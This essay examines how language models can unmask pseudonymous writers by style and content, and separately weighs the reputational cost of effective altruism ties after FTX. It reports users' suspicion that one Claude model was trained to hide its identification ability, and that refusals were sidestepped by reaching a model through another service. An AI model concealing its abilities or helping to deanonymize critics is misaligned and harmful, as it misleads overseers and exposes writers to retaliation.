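Scott Alexander, the essayist who left LessWrong for a personal blog, wrote under his first and middle names. He explained in *Statement on New York Times Article* that he started blogging in college and continued through medical school and his work as a psychiatrist. In early 2020 he learned that the New York Times was planning an article about the blog and meant to print his full name. He objected that patients who could read their psychiatrist's daily thoughts would have too personal a relationship with him. He also feared for his safety because he had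 heard of well-known bloggers being stalked or attacked.

The newspaper wouldn't promise to leave out his real name, so in June 2020 Alexander deleted the blog and replaced it with a single post of protest, which 513,000 people read. He then quit his job to keep his employer and coworkers out of the dispute. He returned under his real name on Substack, a platform that lets readers pay writers directly. The newspaper published the article in February 2021. Alexander disputed several of its claims and called it retaliation, though that is only his side.

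Anyone determined could already find the surname behind the pseudonym, as the newspaper had done on its own. Alexander used the pseudonym to keep patients who searched for their doctor from finding his blog. When he lost it, he also lost a job and months of writing, but he kept his audience and reported making a lot of money after the move. A pseudonymous researcher with 200 readers would have much less to rely on after being identified.

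### The dispute over a right to a pseudonym

Alexander thought that writers start with a right to anonymity and that a newspaper needs a good reason to take it away. Aberdein recounts in *Anonymous Arguments* that the writer Will Wilkinson rejected any such basic right because it would encourage speech that damages liberal societies. Wilkinson wanted readers to be suspicious of pseudonymous authors unless their writing made clear why they needed secrecy. He would be especially suspicious of those who seemed to be hiding because they knew they were breaking norms of acceptable speech.

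The English courts have rejected a legal right to anonymity. In a 2009 case, a police officer who wrote the blog Night Jack failed to stop the London Times from naming him. His superiors then made him delete the blog, and the case appears to have discouraged other police bloggers.

Aberdein argues that Night Jack was valuable mainly because a real officer was reporting what he knew, while Alexander was making arguments that readers could assess without knowing his surname. Aberdein recommends giving anonymous arguments somewhat less credence, partly because readers can't check for conflicts of interest. In 1895, for example, the founding editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had to resign over pseudonymous articles in his defence, many of which he had written himself.

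Trusting anonymous criticism slightly less seems fair, but Wilkinson's extra suspicion would most affect people who criticise powerful funders, because such criticism is most likely to offend a small community. Writers with a long-lived pseudonym can regain some trust because they have a record to lose, but readers still can't rule out that they work for a competitor.

An editor who knows the author's name can help with that. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, which published its first issue in 2021, allows pseudonyms on this basis, although authors used them for only six of the 26 pieces in its first two volumes. In 1833 the editors of a Boston medical journal assured readers that they knew the author of every unsigned paper whose claims depended on authority. The forums have no formal arrangement like this, though some users have offered to vouch privately for anonymous critics.

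### How wording points to a person

Stylometry identifies authors from habits of wording and style, which don't have to be striking. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but used in different proportions by different people.

Suppose one author writes "because" nine times out of ten when a synonym would also do, and another writes it half the time. A single "because" favours the first author by only 1.8 to 1. But the first author is about 40 times as likely as the second to write "because" in exactly nine of ten such choices. Long texts contain many more habits like this one, which together can be strong evidence of who wrote them.

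Identification also depends on how many people could have written the text. Each piece of evidence that doubles the odds is worth one bit, and picking one person out of *N* takes roughly log₂ *N* bits. Picking one out of the roughly 490 million people in English-speaking countries takes about 29. If a critic's subject and vocabulary show that they belong to a group of 1,000 people in AI safety, an investigator needs only about ten more, and the "because" example alone supplies about five. Writing habits overlap and vary from text to text, so identifying someone takes more writing than these figures suggest.

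By late 2022, one person could do this cheaply for a whole site. *Using stylometry to find HN users with alternate accounts* (costco, 2022) describes a site that listed the Hacker News users whose writing most resembled a given user's. The server used to build it cost $8 for a day. The site matched several accounts that costco already suspected had the same owner, though the checking was informal.

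Jeff Kaufman, a regular writer on the EA Forum, then tried the same thing on that forum and LessWrong. Kaufman (2023), in *Linking Alt Accounts*, reported training a program on half of the writing from the two forums and testing it on the other half. The program consistently linked accounts and found at least one secret second account that Kaufman already knew about. He published no accuracy figures and looked at the results only enough to be fairly sure that the program worked. The test suggested that throwaway accounts on these forums were vulnerable, but it didn't show how many.

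### Matching accounts at scale

In February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues published accuracy figures in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They couldn't check their answers for people who were really hiding, so they started with people whose identities were known. One test used 338 Hacker News users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked a language model with web access to identify each person.

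The model correctly identified 226 of the 338 targets, a recall of 67%. It gave 25 wrong names and otherwise mostly gave no answer. Of the names it gave, 90% were correct (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

At 90% precision, a list of 100 suspects wrongly names about ten people. The list doesn't show which ten, and an innocent person will find it hard to prove they didn't write something.

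In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's Hacker News accounts. An employer checking an applicant, or one of Alexander's patients, would search in this direction. Another test used Reddit users who had posted both on a general film board and on more specialised ones. The team treated each person's posts in the two places as two people's, then tried to match them using only the opinions of films they expressed.

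| Test | Condition | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 1,000 candidates | 68% |
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 candidates | 55% |
| Film discussions on Reddit | One film in common | 3% |
| Film discussions on Reddit | Ten or more films in common | 48% |

An older method, which compared attributes such as employers and cities, reached 0.1% on the full set of Hacker News accounts. Making the pool 89 times larger lowered the new method's result by only 13 percentage points, while the amount people had written about the same films had a much larger effect. In a third test, the team split Reddit users' histories in two, with a one-year gap between the halves, and still matched about a third of users at 99% precision.

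These methods mostly used the content of people's writing rather than its style. Someone who mentions a city, a former job and an unusual hobby can reveal who they are even if their prose is neutral.

The team also tried to identify real people whom Anthropic had tried to make anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the team attempted to identify 33 of them. The model returned 11 names. Nobody could confirm the matches, so the team judged them by hand and decided that nine fit the interviews and two didn't.

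Recall would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide. A user who links to their own LinkedIn page has little reason to be careful, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues argue that wrong guesses should be no more common in real use, so a match would still usually be right.

That depends on whether the person is among the candidates at all. The paper gives a formula for this, which in simpler notation is:

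precision = *pT* / (*pT* + *pF* + (1 − *p*)*A*)

Here *p* is the share of targets who are among the candidates. *T* is the share of those targets whom the method matches correctly, and *F* is the share it matches to the wrong person. *A* is the share of absent targets for whom it still names somebody. Suppose that *T* is 50% and that *F* and *A* are both 5%. If every target is among the candidates, precision is 91%. If only one in ten targets is among them, precision falls to 50%, even though the method is the same.

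A funder that compared an anonymous attack only with its applicants' writing could therefore blame an applicant for something a former employee wrote. An investigator can reduce this risk by accepting only the strongest matches. In the Reddit data, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the method could still find about 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision.

### Naming an author from a single text

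In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that a model could identify an author without a list of candidates or a web search. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, named Piper as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished column. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander.

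Opus 4.7 also identified Piper from a school progress report, a film review and a 15-year-old college application essay. With a fantasy novel, it needed about 500 words. Piper had turned off the model's memory, and a friend got the same result on another computer. The reasons the model gave were often nonsense, so a plausible explanation shouldn't make anyone more confident that the name is right.

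Other prolific writers had similar results. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify her. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, Kaufman (2026) tried three unpublished paragraphs, and Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini each identified the author of all three. None recognised Kaufman's college application drafts from 2003. Kaufman's first test, three years earlier, had required custom software and a copy of the forums' text to link accounts.

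LessWrong users who repeated the experiment got mixed results. One, who described themselves as a very minor internet presence, found that Opus 4.7 reliably named them from two paragraphs about a martial art they had hardly ever mentioned online. Another had four successes and four failures, and thought the model had succeeded by recognising the subject rather than the style. The model didn't recognise a third, who had written a lot under a few pseudonyms, mostly in replies scattered through other people's discussions.

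Home experiments like these are easy to spoil. One of Piper's readers kept getting the wrong names until they noticed that their account settings included a list of favourite writers, which the model was choosing from. People a model has identified are also more likely to post about it than people it hasn't.

The next version, Opus 4.8, refused much more often. The minor internet presence never got it to name them. Another user needed four turns to get it to guess, and their name wasn't among its first 20 suggestions, although it had recognised them in an earlier test. Some users suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide an ability it still had, and one had noticed Claude making guesses suspiciously close to the answer before giving up. Others pointed out that Opus 4.8 also did worse on some unrelated tests, and nobody outside the company could tell these explanations apart.

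Later models can identify authors from their writing, whatever happened to Opus 4.8. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, published by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues in November 2026, reports the largest test so far. One of the team had helped run ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020, and still had 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 people. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Given a single review and no web access, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 55% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 5% for an openly available model from DeepSeek.

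The team also tested comments posted on Reddit after the models finished training. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of them, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which is less than two months older. The models' stated confidence was also a useful guide to which answers were right. Across the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its confidence was at least 25%. An investigator who used only those answers would make about 13 mistakes in every 100 accusations, close to the ten in the earlier example.

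Experts have always been able to guess who wrote some anonymous reviews, but they aren't very good at it. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026), human researchers correctly guessed who wrote a piece of scientific text 11% of the time, while language models did so 42% of the time.

### Why prolific writers are easier to identify

The results depend heavily on how much of a person's writing a model has already read. Desai and colleagues grouped Reddit users by how often they had posted on the same board in the previous year. Fable 5.2 identified 2% of comments by people who hadn't posted there, 13% by people with up to 50 posts, and 69% by people with more than 500. The team also asked models how familiar they were with particular names. Fable 5.2 recognised none of the reviews by people it reported not knowing at all, and 76% of those by people it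 reported knowing well.

The length of the anonymous text matters too, though apparently less. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Subject matter alone can also narrow the list of candidates. Opus 5.5 was given details of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked to name researchers who worked on each problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time from five keywords and 53% of the time from the title and abstract. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right 76% of the time.

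A critic who has never published anything else is therefore fairly hard to identify. Piper tried passages by friends with little public writing, and Opus 4.7 couldn't name the friends. A single post from a throwaway account is much riskier for someone with 300 signed posts on LessWrong, because the model can compare it with those posts. People who follow the usual advice to write publicly under their own names give up some of their ability to criticise anonymously later.

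Newcomers aren't entirely safe either, because a model that doesn't know the author may name someone in the same social circle. When Piper gave Opus 4.7 a friend's messages from a private chat group, it named two other members, one of them Piper. A LessWrong user asked for five guesses about who wrote each of five posts. The model put that user first every time, and its other guesses were always rationalists or people close to the rationalist community. One well-known writer appeared on all five lists. People in a small community pick up each other's phrases, so when an unknown member writes an anonymous critique, suspicion could fall on one of the community's more prolific writers.

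The owner of a long-lived pseudonym may have published enough for a model to recognise the pseudonym from a single new comment, as Fable 5.2 did with Reddit usernames, without anyone learning the owner's legal name. That would still be a problem for a pseudonymous writer who used a throwaway account to attack a friend's organisation. To find the legal name, an investigator would need either writing published under that name for comparison or enough personal details, which years of posting tend to supply.

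### What the forums give away

A forum's karma system can reveal who wrote an anonymous post even if the text doesn't. LessWrong's developers have considered letting users post anonymously from their normal accounts and reveal themselves later if they wished. But a vote on a post also changes its author's karma. If an anonymous post gained ten points and one user's public total rose by ten at the same moment, anyone watching could probably guess who wrote it. The forum could stop counting votes on anonymous posts towards karma, but the author would then earn no standing from a good one.

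A separate account avoids this problem. It also keeps the two names apart if someone breaks into the site, provided that nothing in the account data connects them. But the author starts again with no karma and a weak vote. Some people worry that a second account breaks the rules. One of LessWrong's developers said they didn't mind second accounts as long as the owner didn't use them to upvote their own posts.

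Even separate accounts protect a writer only if the site's software is secure. Lermen and colleagues note that researchers recovered the internet addresses behind 66% of posts on Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum for economists, by exploiting a weakness in how the site generated usernames. Disguising their style would not have protected the people who wrote those posts.

### Disguises and their limits

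Researchers have worked for more than two decades on changing a writer's style without changing the meaning, according to *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023). Language models have made this easy. Kaufman recommended in 2023 that people have a model rewrite anything they posted from a second account, and in 2026 suggested having the model imitate Piper's style, which would also give Piper deniability if she ever wrote anything anonymously.

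Rewriting a text to hide who wrote it helps some people much more than others. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini disguise the style of their texts, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on a set of private peer reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on research papers. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 knew very well, it recognised 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Rewriting kept the ideas, examples and preoccupations, which can be as distinctive as the wording.

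On the AI safety forums, this defence also conflicts with the rules on machine-written text. LessWrong wouldn't accept a rewritten critique as a throwaway account's first post. The EA Forum would probably label the critique as AI-written, and some readers would take it less seriously. Both forums could make an exception for critics who explain privately to a moderator why they need a disguise, though they would then have to trust the moderator.

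Leaving out personal details protects against methods that rely on facts about the author. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen advises pseudonymous users to ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. But a critic often needs details to be believed. "I worked there in 2022 and saw the budget" is much better evidence than "people say the budget is wrong", but it may also narrow the possible authors to five people.

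A critic could instead give the details to a trusted person who is willing to publish the criticism under their own name. That person could check the claims, leave out whatever would identify the source, and write it in their own words. The published text would be in the signer's style, and readers would have someone to hold responsible. The signer takes on any risk of retaliation, so this works best when they are well established.

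Lermen also suggests that sites limit bulk copying of their users' posts. This would make large searches more expensive, but authors who delete their posts can't remove their style from a model that has already learned it. AI companies can train their models to refuse, but refusals were unreliable in the tests. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the team used Anthropic's coding tool, and for only 14 when they reached the same model through a different service. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an openly available model, although the one in the November test was much worse at the task.

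Models can imitate an author's style to some extent. When Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of Reddit users it could already recognise, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the imitated user in 45% of cases. Some people hope that easy imitation will make stylistic evidence worthless, since an accused author could always say that somebody had copied their style. That defence might matter in court, but a hiring manager choosing between two good candidates doesn't need proof, and may never mention the suspicion to the person it concerns.

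### What a pseudonym is still worth

Posting anonymously is still safer than signing, but the advantage has shrunk. In the earlier example, signing a critique with a 20% risk of losing two years' income had an expected cost of almost five months' income. If a throwaway account has a 30% chance of being traced, and the funder would react just as badly on finding out, posting from it has an expected cost of about six weeks' income instead of zero. Some critics will still think that worthwhile, but others who would have posted when the expected cost seemed to be zero will say nothing.

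The risk of being identified also outlasts the debate that prompted a post. People who posted critiques from throwaway accounts in 2023 were guarding against the identification methods available then, but their posts are still online for any later model to read. Someone deciding what to post now has to guess how good identification will be when they next apply for a job.

A throwaway account loses its whole purpose once someone traces it to its owner. A long-lived pseudonym still has its record after exposure, and a funder who admired the posts can still admire them after learning who wrote them, much as Alexander's readers did. A long-lived pseudonym is therefore still a reasonable way to build a reputation for someone who would find exposure embarrassing but not ruinous. It is much less useful to someone whose job depends on keeping the two names separate.

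Few people have been exposed in this way so far, at least publicly. Weinberg's *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (2026) quotes a follow-up article in which Piper called the erosion of anonymity "still incomplete". A philosopher who commented on Weinberg's post said that reviewers in their field could nearly always find out who had written an anonymous paper, but often chose not to because it would go against the spirit of the system. Funders and employers in AI safety could likewise promise not to identify anonymous critics. That would restrain a curious grantmaker, but critics would still have to worry about anyone else with a grudge and access to a good model.

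## The cost of being known as an effective altruist or rationalist after FTX

Many anonymous critics hide their names from people inside effective altruism. Since FTX collapsed in November 2022, some members have also had a reason to hide their membership from outsiders.

FTX was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges. In early November 2022, its customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX couldn't pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm use customers' deposits, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

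Bankman-Fried had said publicly that he was getting rich to give the money away, and he was probably the most famous effective altruist. FTX's Future Fund, which opened in early 2022, had made AI safety one of its main causes. Its staff resigned as FTX collapsed. Some grantees never received money they were counting on, and others had to negotiate with the bankruptcy estate over money they had already received. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, settled with the estate with the help of $1.7 million from Jaan Tallinn and an associated organisation.

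An AI safety researcher who had never taken money from FTX might still use the same forums as people who had, and anyone could find this out by searching the researcher's name.

### Most strangers have never heard of it

Few Americans could hold EA against a job applicant, because few know what it is. The pollster YouGov reported in 2023 that 22% were familiar with it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (November 2023) argues that this figure was far too high, because people often claim to know a term when they only recognise the words in it. In a survey that October, about 16% of US adults claimed to have heard of EA, but only about 3% passed further checks, and about 1% passed the strictest. Polling from May 2022, before FTX collapsed, gave similar results, so the scandal had not made the movement widely known.

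Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism (EA), while 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Only 1–2% could explain EA even loosely. Of those, 65–70% felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative.

People who knew about both EA and FTX liked EA less. On the strictest test of awareness, they gave it an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from people who hadn't heard of FTX. That doesn't prove the scandal changed their minds, since people who follow technology news may have had other reasons to dislike the movement. The comparison is also based on few people, about 55 to 110 (1–2% of 5,600). Memory of the scandal may be fading too, since 16% of adults had heard of FTX, three percentage points lower than in the previous year's survey.

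The researchers also described EA to people who didn't know it. Among Democrats, 67% responded positively and 4% negatively, compared with 50% and 10% among Republicans. Approval had fallen since 2024 in nearly every group, with some of the largest drops among Republicans. An applicant to a Republican office might reasonably consider this, though most Republicans were still neutral or positive about the idea itself.

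Students seemed similarly unconcerned. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, from June 2023, reports a campus survey that ran from the month of the collapse until February 2023. Of 233 students who had come across EA, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. But the survey asked what EA meant and where they had first heard of it. As one commenter pointed out, a student who thought less of EA because of FTX might answer both questions without mentioning it. Asking students about their concerns with EA would have been a better test.

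### Members were less willing to use the name

Members of the movement reacted much more strongly. David Moss and Willem Sleegers of Rethink Priorities reported on a December 2022 survey of 1,312 of them. On a ten-point scale, respondents' average satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower than they remembered it being before the collapse. Thirty-one per cent had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, and 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly. Only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's principles.

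People who prioritized AI and other long-term risks were less inclined to distance themselves from the movement than those who prioritized global poverty. That may be because AI safety jobs were more closely tied to the movement, or because people focused on long-term risks had been happier with it to begin with.

In a follow-up survey a year later, 31% of 398 respondents had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA, and about 6% had stopped permanently. About 7% no longer used its online spaces, which may have contributed a little to the decline of the EA Forum. These figures leave out people who had left EA altogether, since they were unlikely to answer a survey for members.

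Satisfaction later recovered somewhat. *EA Survey 2022* gives an average of 7.16 out of ten, including answers from before the collapse. The average was 6.77 in the smaller follow-up and 7.11 in 2024. In 2024, 53% of respondents rated their comfort with telling others about their involvement above the midpoint of the scale.

### Nobody surveyed the people who matter most to a candidate

A job seeker needs to know what a few dozen employers think, and national polls are a poor guide to that. *Pulse 2024* suggests that awareness of effective altruism could average more than 10% at elite US universities and is probably also high among young people working in Silicon Valley.

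Suppose that 2% of ordinary hiring managers know what EA is, and a quarter of those dislike it. Only one manager in 200 would then mind an applicant's connection to it. At an AI company where 60% know about EA and a quarter of those dislike it, 15% would mind, or about one in seven. An applicant could therefore face a much greater risk there even if people who know about EA are no more likely to dislike it than they are elsewhere.

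When the 2023 figures came out, a reader asked whether anyone planned to survey machine-learning researchers, Bay Area technology workers or academics at leading universities. The reader suspected these groups might think worse of EA than its members or the general public did. The reply was that none was planned, although such a survey would be useful for deciding how AI safety projects should present themselves.

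Some people also claimed that those working in policy had been unusually alarmed by FTX. One of those who compiled the figures found this plausible, but guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared about the movement's troubles. A policy worker might still reasonably hide an affiliation that few colleagues would mind, if one hostile colleague could do a lot of damage.

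### What Anthropic's leaders said

Without surveys of employers, the best evidence is how organisations have behaved. Anthropic is the most striking case because of its close ties to EA. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign a well-known EA pledge to give away part of one's income. Daniela Amodei, its president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, who joined Anthropic in 2025. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can exercise significant control over the company.

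Yet in 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on EA, didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character and had signed the same pledge, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA wasn't a theme there.

An EA Forum post accused the Amodeis of dishonesty and listed the connections to effective altruism. The writer accepted that they needn't call themselves effective altruists, but thought they could have said that many people at Anthropic were motivated by the movement's principles. An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist agreed that the quotes were misleading on their own. The employee called Anthropic far more influenced by EA than almost any other large firm, though far less than an EA organisation, and asked readers to allow for how journalists choose quotes.

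Commenters disagreed about whether there was much stigma to avoid. One thought that hardly anyone cared about EA except its members and a few bad-faith critics, and that evasive answers helped those critics. Another thought that many people in AI had bad associations with EA, partly because of Bankman-Fried and partly because they believed EA was behind the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. This commenter thought that belief was mistaken.

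People still used Anthropic's connection to effective altruism (EA) against it, despite the company's distance from the movement. After the Wall Street Journal profiled Askell in February 2026, spiked's *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (2026) attacked EA by name and called the project Askell promoted "radically misanthropic".

### Attacks from Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Such funding is common in Washington, and the fellows' employers had chosen to take them. But Politico presented it as a way for wealthy donors with ties to AI companies to influence policy. It could easily have used a fellow with a long EA Forum history as an example.

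In 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology and attempting "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that suited itself, according to Fortune (2025). 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him complaining that the company was trying to bring in AI regulation through Democratic states such as California. He also saw the company's leaders as "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*.

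None of these complaints depended on FTX or effective altruism. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 and opposed a ban on state AI laws, and Dario Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election. But by February 2026, the movement's name had itself become an insult. During a dispute over the military's use of Claude, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism.

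EA Forum posts may therefore hurt someone applying for a government job more by looking partisan than by reminding people of the FTX fraud. This risk depends on who is in power, and not every reader would be affected. Lightcone, which designed the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, says that the US vice president and many federal officials read it. They didn't have to approve of where the scenario came from to be interested in it.

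### A funder changes its name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, about a month after the row between Sacks and Anthropic. The organisation gave reasons other than distancing itself from EA, though the change could be read as another attempt to do that.

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation had worked mostly for one foundation, Good Ventures, and now wanted to advise many donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations, and the "Open" in its old name suggested a level of transparency that it had found hard to maintain as it grew. Its leaders began discussing a change in February 2025, well before the autumn's attacks, and were prepared to keep the old name if they didn't find one they liked better.

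When asked on the EA Forum whether Coefficient Giving's relationship with EA was changing, a staff member answered "Nope" and said it would continue to fund the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar groups. The staff member added that the confusion over its former name was real, because some journalists had thought it was part of OpenAI and some potential grantees had mistaken it for the Open Society Foundations.

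In the Vox interview *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), the philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the change wasn't meant to solve a problem. The interviewer described the organisation as "inescapably associated" with EA. The new name may still make it easier to approach donors who dislike the movement. But the organisation has publicly promised to keep funding the movement's main organisation, which suggests it doesn't want to cut its ties.

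### Lightcone's missing funders

Funding is stronger evidence of distancing than names are. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone said that many of the institutions that used to support it had stopped giving or now gave much less. It attributed this to "political or institutional constraints on their giving" rather than doubts about its work. It needed about $2 million for the coming year and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

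Lightcone believed that Coefficient still had some kind of blacklist that prevented it from recommending grants to Lightcone. It said the Coefficient staff who assessed its work thought well of it but couldn't recommend grants because of their funders' political and reputational concerns. The EA Infrastructure Fund had given Lightcone a grant that year, but Lightcone expected the fund's new leaders to be much more wary of being associated with it.

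Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, had given a slightly different account a year earlier. Good Ventures had decided to leave Lightcone's broad area of work, so Open Philanthropy never decided whether to continue its support. Rose thought that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had done a lot of good. In a 2023 survey of about 350 people whose work Open Philanthropy considered promising, around 40 had put LessWrong among their four most important influences, not counting Yudkowsky's writing.

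Rose's account supports Lightcone on the main point, that the grants ended for some reason other than grantmakers judging its work to be poor. But Rose wasn't sure whether Open Philanthropy would have continued the grants if Good Ventures had stayed in the area, and suspected that extra money did less good at Lightcone than at many other grantees. Rose also didn't explain why Good Ventures had left.

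One critic advised against donating to Lightcone because of how its leader handled conflicts, and because running LessWrong alone would cost much less than Lightcone was spending. One reader wanted to support its conference centre but wasn't confident that LessWrong was better for the world than ordinary blogs. Some of Lightcone's money problems came more directly from FTX. Tallinn had treated part of the settlement money as an advance, so for the time being Lightcone would receive only half of whatever the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for it.

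A foundation that avoids Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, can still fund a researcher who posts there. Lightcone's forum, events and campaigns could each embarrass a donor who helps pay for them. A grant to a researcher supports one project, and few journalists would look through the comments that the researcher left on other people's posts.

In October 2025 Lightcone built a website in about a week for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could gain more votes. Lightcone's reputation didn't prevent it from getting the job, but the report's team asked it to publish a disclaimer saying that they had hired Lightcone only because it could build an excellent site quickly, and that they did not endorse its other activities or philosophical views.

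### The same posts, read by different employers

This evidence shows members avoiding a label, companies managing their image, officials attacking a company, and donors leaving an area. None of it tracks job applicants, so it doesn't show how many, if any, lost a job because an employer found their EA Forum or LessWrong profile. Researchers could come closest to measuring an effect on hiring by sending employers matched applications, identical except for a mention of EA. If the mention lowered the rate of interview invitations from 20% to 15%, they would need about 900 applications of each kind for a good chance of detecting it. The whole AI safety field couldn't support a test that large, but one on ordinary technology or policy jobs might be possible.

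The interviews about hiring in AI safety provide better evidence that familiarity with the community helps at some organisations. So the same forum history could help with one employer and hurt with another.

Whether a visible forum history helps a candidate can depend on where they apply. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candidate with no such history has a 10% chance of an interview at any employer, and that a good posting history raises this to 15% at an AI safety nonprofit but lowers it to 7% at a congressional office. A candidate who applies to ten of each can expect 2.2 interviews with the history and 2.0 without it. A candidate who applies to four nonprofits and 16 offices can expect about 1.7 with the history and 2.0 without it.

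A candidate can tailor their CV to each employer, but everyone who searches for their name sees the same posts, including a government office they apply to years later.

Employers may also take a LessWrong profile as a sign of support for effective altruism. Someone can use the site for its technical posts and reject most of effective altruism, but a hiring manager in Washington is unlikely to know the difference between the two communities.

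### Whether to mention it

The simplest argument for keeping quiet about a connection to EA or rationalism is that the label often gives strangers the wrong idea. A researcher who agrees with a few EA arguments may not want to answer for Bankman-Fried, and a journalist or interviewer may not give them time to explain. There is also an unselfish argument. One donor to LessWrong worried that the most important thing about AI risk might be who politicians associated with it, since they might be more willing to listen if they thought of respected professors rather than "nerdy weirdos like many of us here". On that view, a researcher with an academic post might do more good by not mentioning the community.

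Openness can also invite unpleasant attention from inside the movement. Some critics of Daniela Amodei's comments quoted her 2017 wedding page, which had mentioned the couple's excitement about EA. Others thought this was unfair. One person who had tried to recruit leaders for EA organisations said that several candidates had declined partly because they didn't want people discussing their personal lives on the EA Forum.

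One argument for being open about ties to effective altruism (EA) is that forum profiles, pledges and old talks are easy to find, and a false denial can do more harm than the connection. But most of the people who mocked Anthropic's answers about EA knew the movement well. An official who already disliked EA might react as badly to a frank answer as to a denial.

Hiding an affiliation with effective altruism also makes the label worse for everyone who keeps it. Suppose outsiders know of 12 effective altruists, ten respected and two disgraced. If eight of the respected ones stop using the name, the disgraced share rises from one in six to half. Each of the eight may have made a sensible choice, but the next newcomer with an EA Forum profile is associated with a group that has a worse reputation. Several commenters made a version of this argument, and one said that people who had received money,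 staff or ideas from the movement owed it some public credit.

The accusation of concealment is strongest where money is involved. One commenter guessed that people sympathetic to EA held Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Another replied that this gave the whole movement a conflict of interest, because its researchers might go easy on Anthropic or favour rules that suited it. A policymaker who takes advice on AI regulation needs to know who funds the adviser and what those funders own. A popular post the adviser once wrote about charity matters much less, and leaving it off a CV is not deceptive.

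Daniela Amodei later gave an answer closer to what the critics had wanted. She compared her position to overlapping with a political ideology in some ways without having a political affiliation. Some EA Forum readers still saw this as public relations, but others found it warmer and more accurate than calling the term outdated.

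## Where reputations are made now: traffic figures and newer channels

A forum history can help or hurt a candidate only if somebody sees it. The EA Forum has lost many readers, but LessWrong had its busiest year in 2025. These figures give only mixed support to the idea that people in AI safety now earn their reputations mainly on X, Substack and podcasts, since such a shift should reduce readership on both forums.

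### The EA Forum shrank while LessWrong grew

The EA Forum had 5,509 users in November 2022 and 3,561 in November 2024, a fall of 35%. November 2022 was unusually busy because FTX had just collapsed. Cheng (2025) pointed out in *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* that usage was still higher than in early 2022, so the fall could partly be a return to normal. Cheng, who had recently taken charge of the forum, was still concerned.

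The missing users may have lost interest in effective altruism rather than moved to another website. Applications to the movement's main conferences fell by 42% between 2022 and 2024, which one forum user took as a sign that interest had cooled generally. A member of the forum's staff thought the explanation was more complicated, because the events team had also had less money to spend and traffic to 80,000 Hours hadn't declined.

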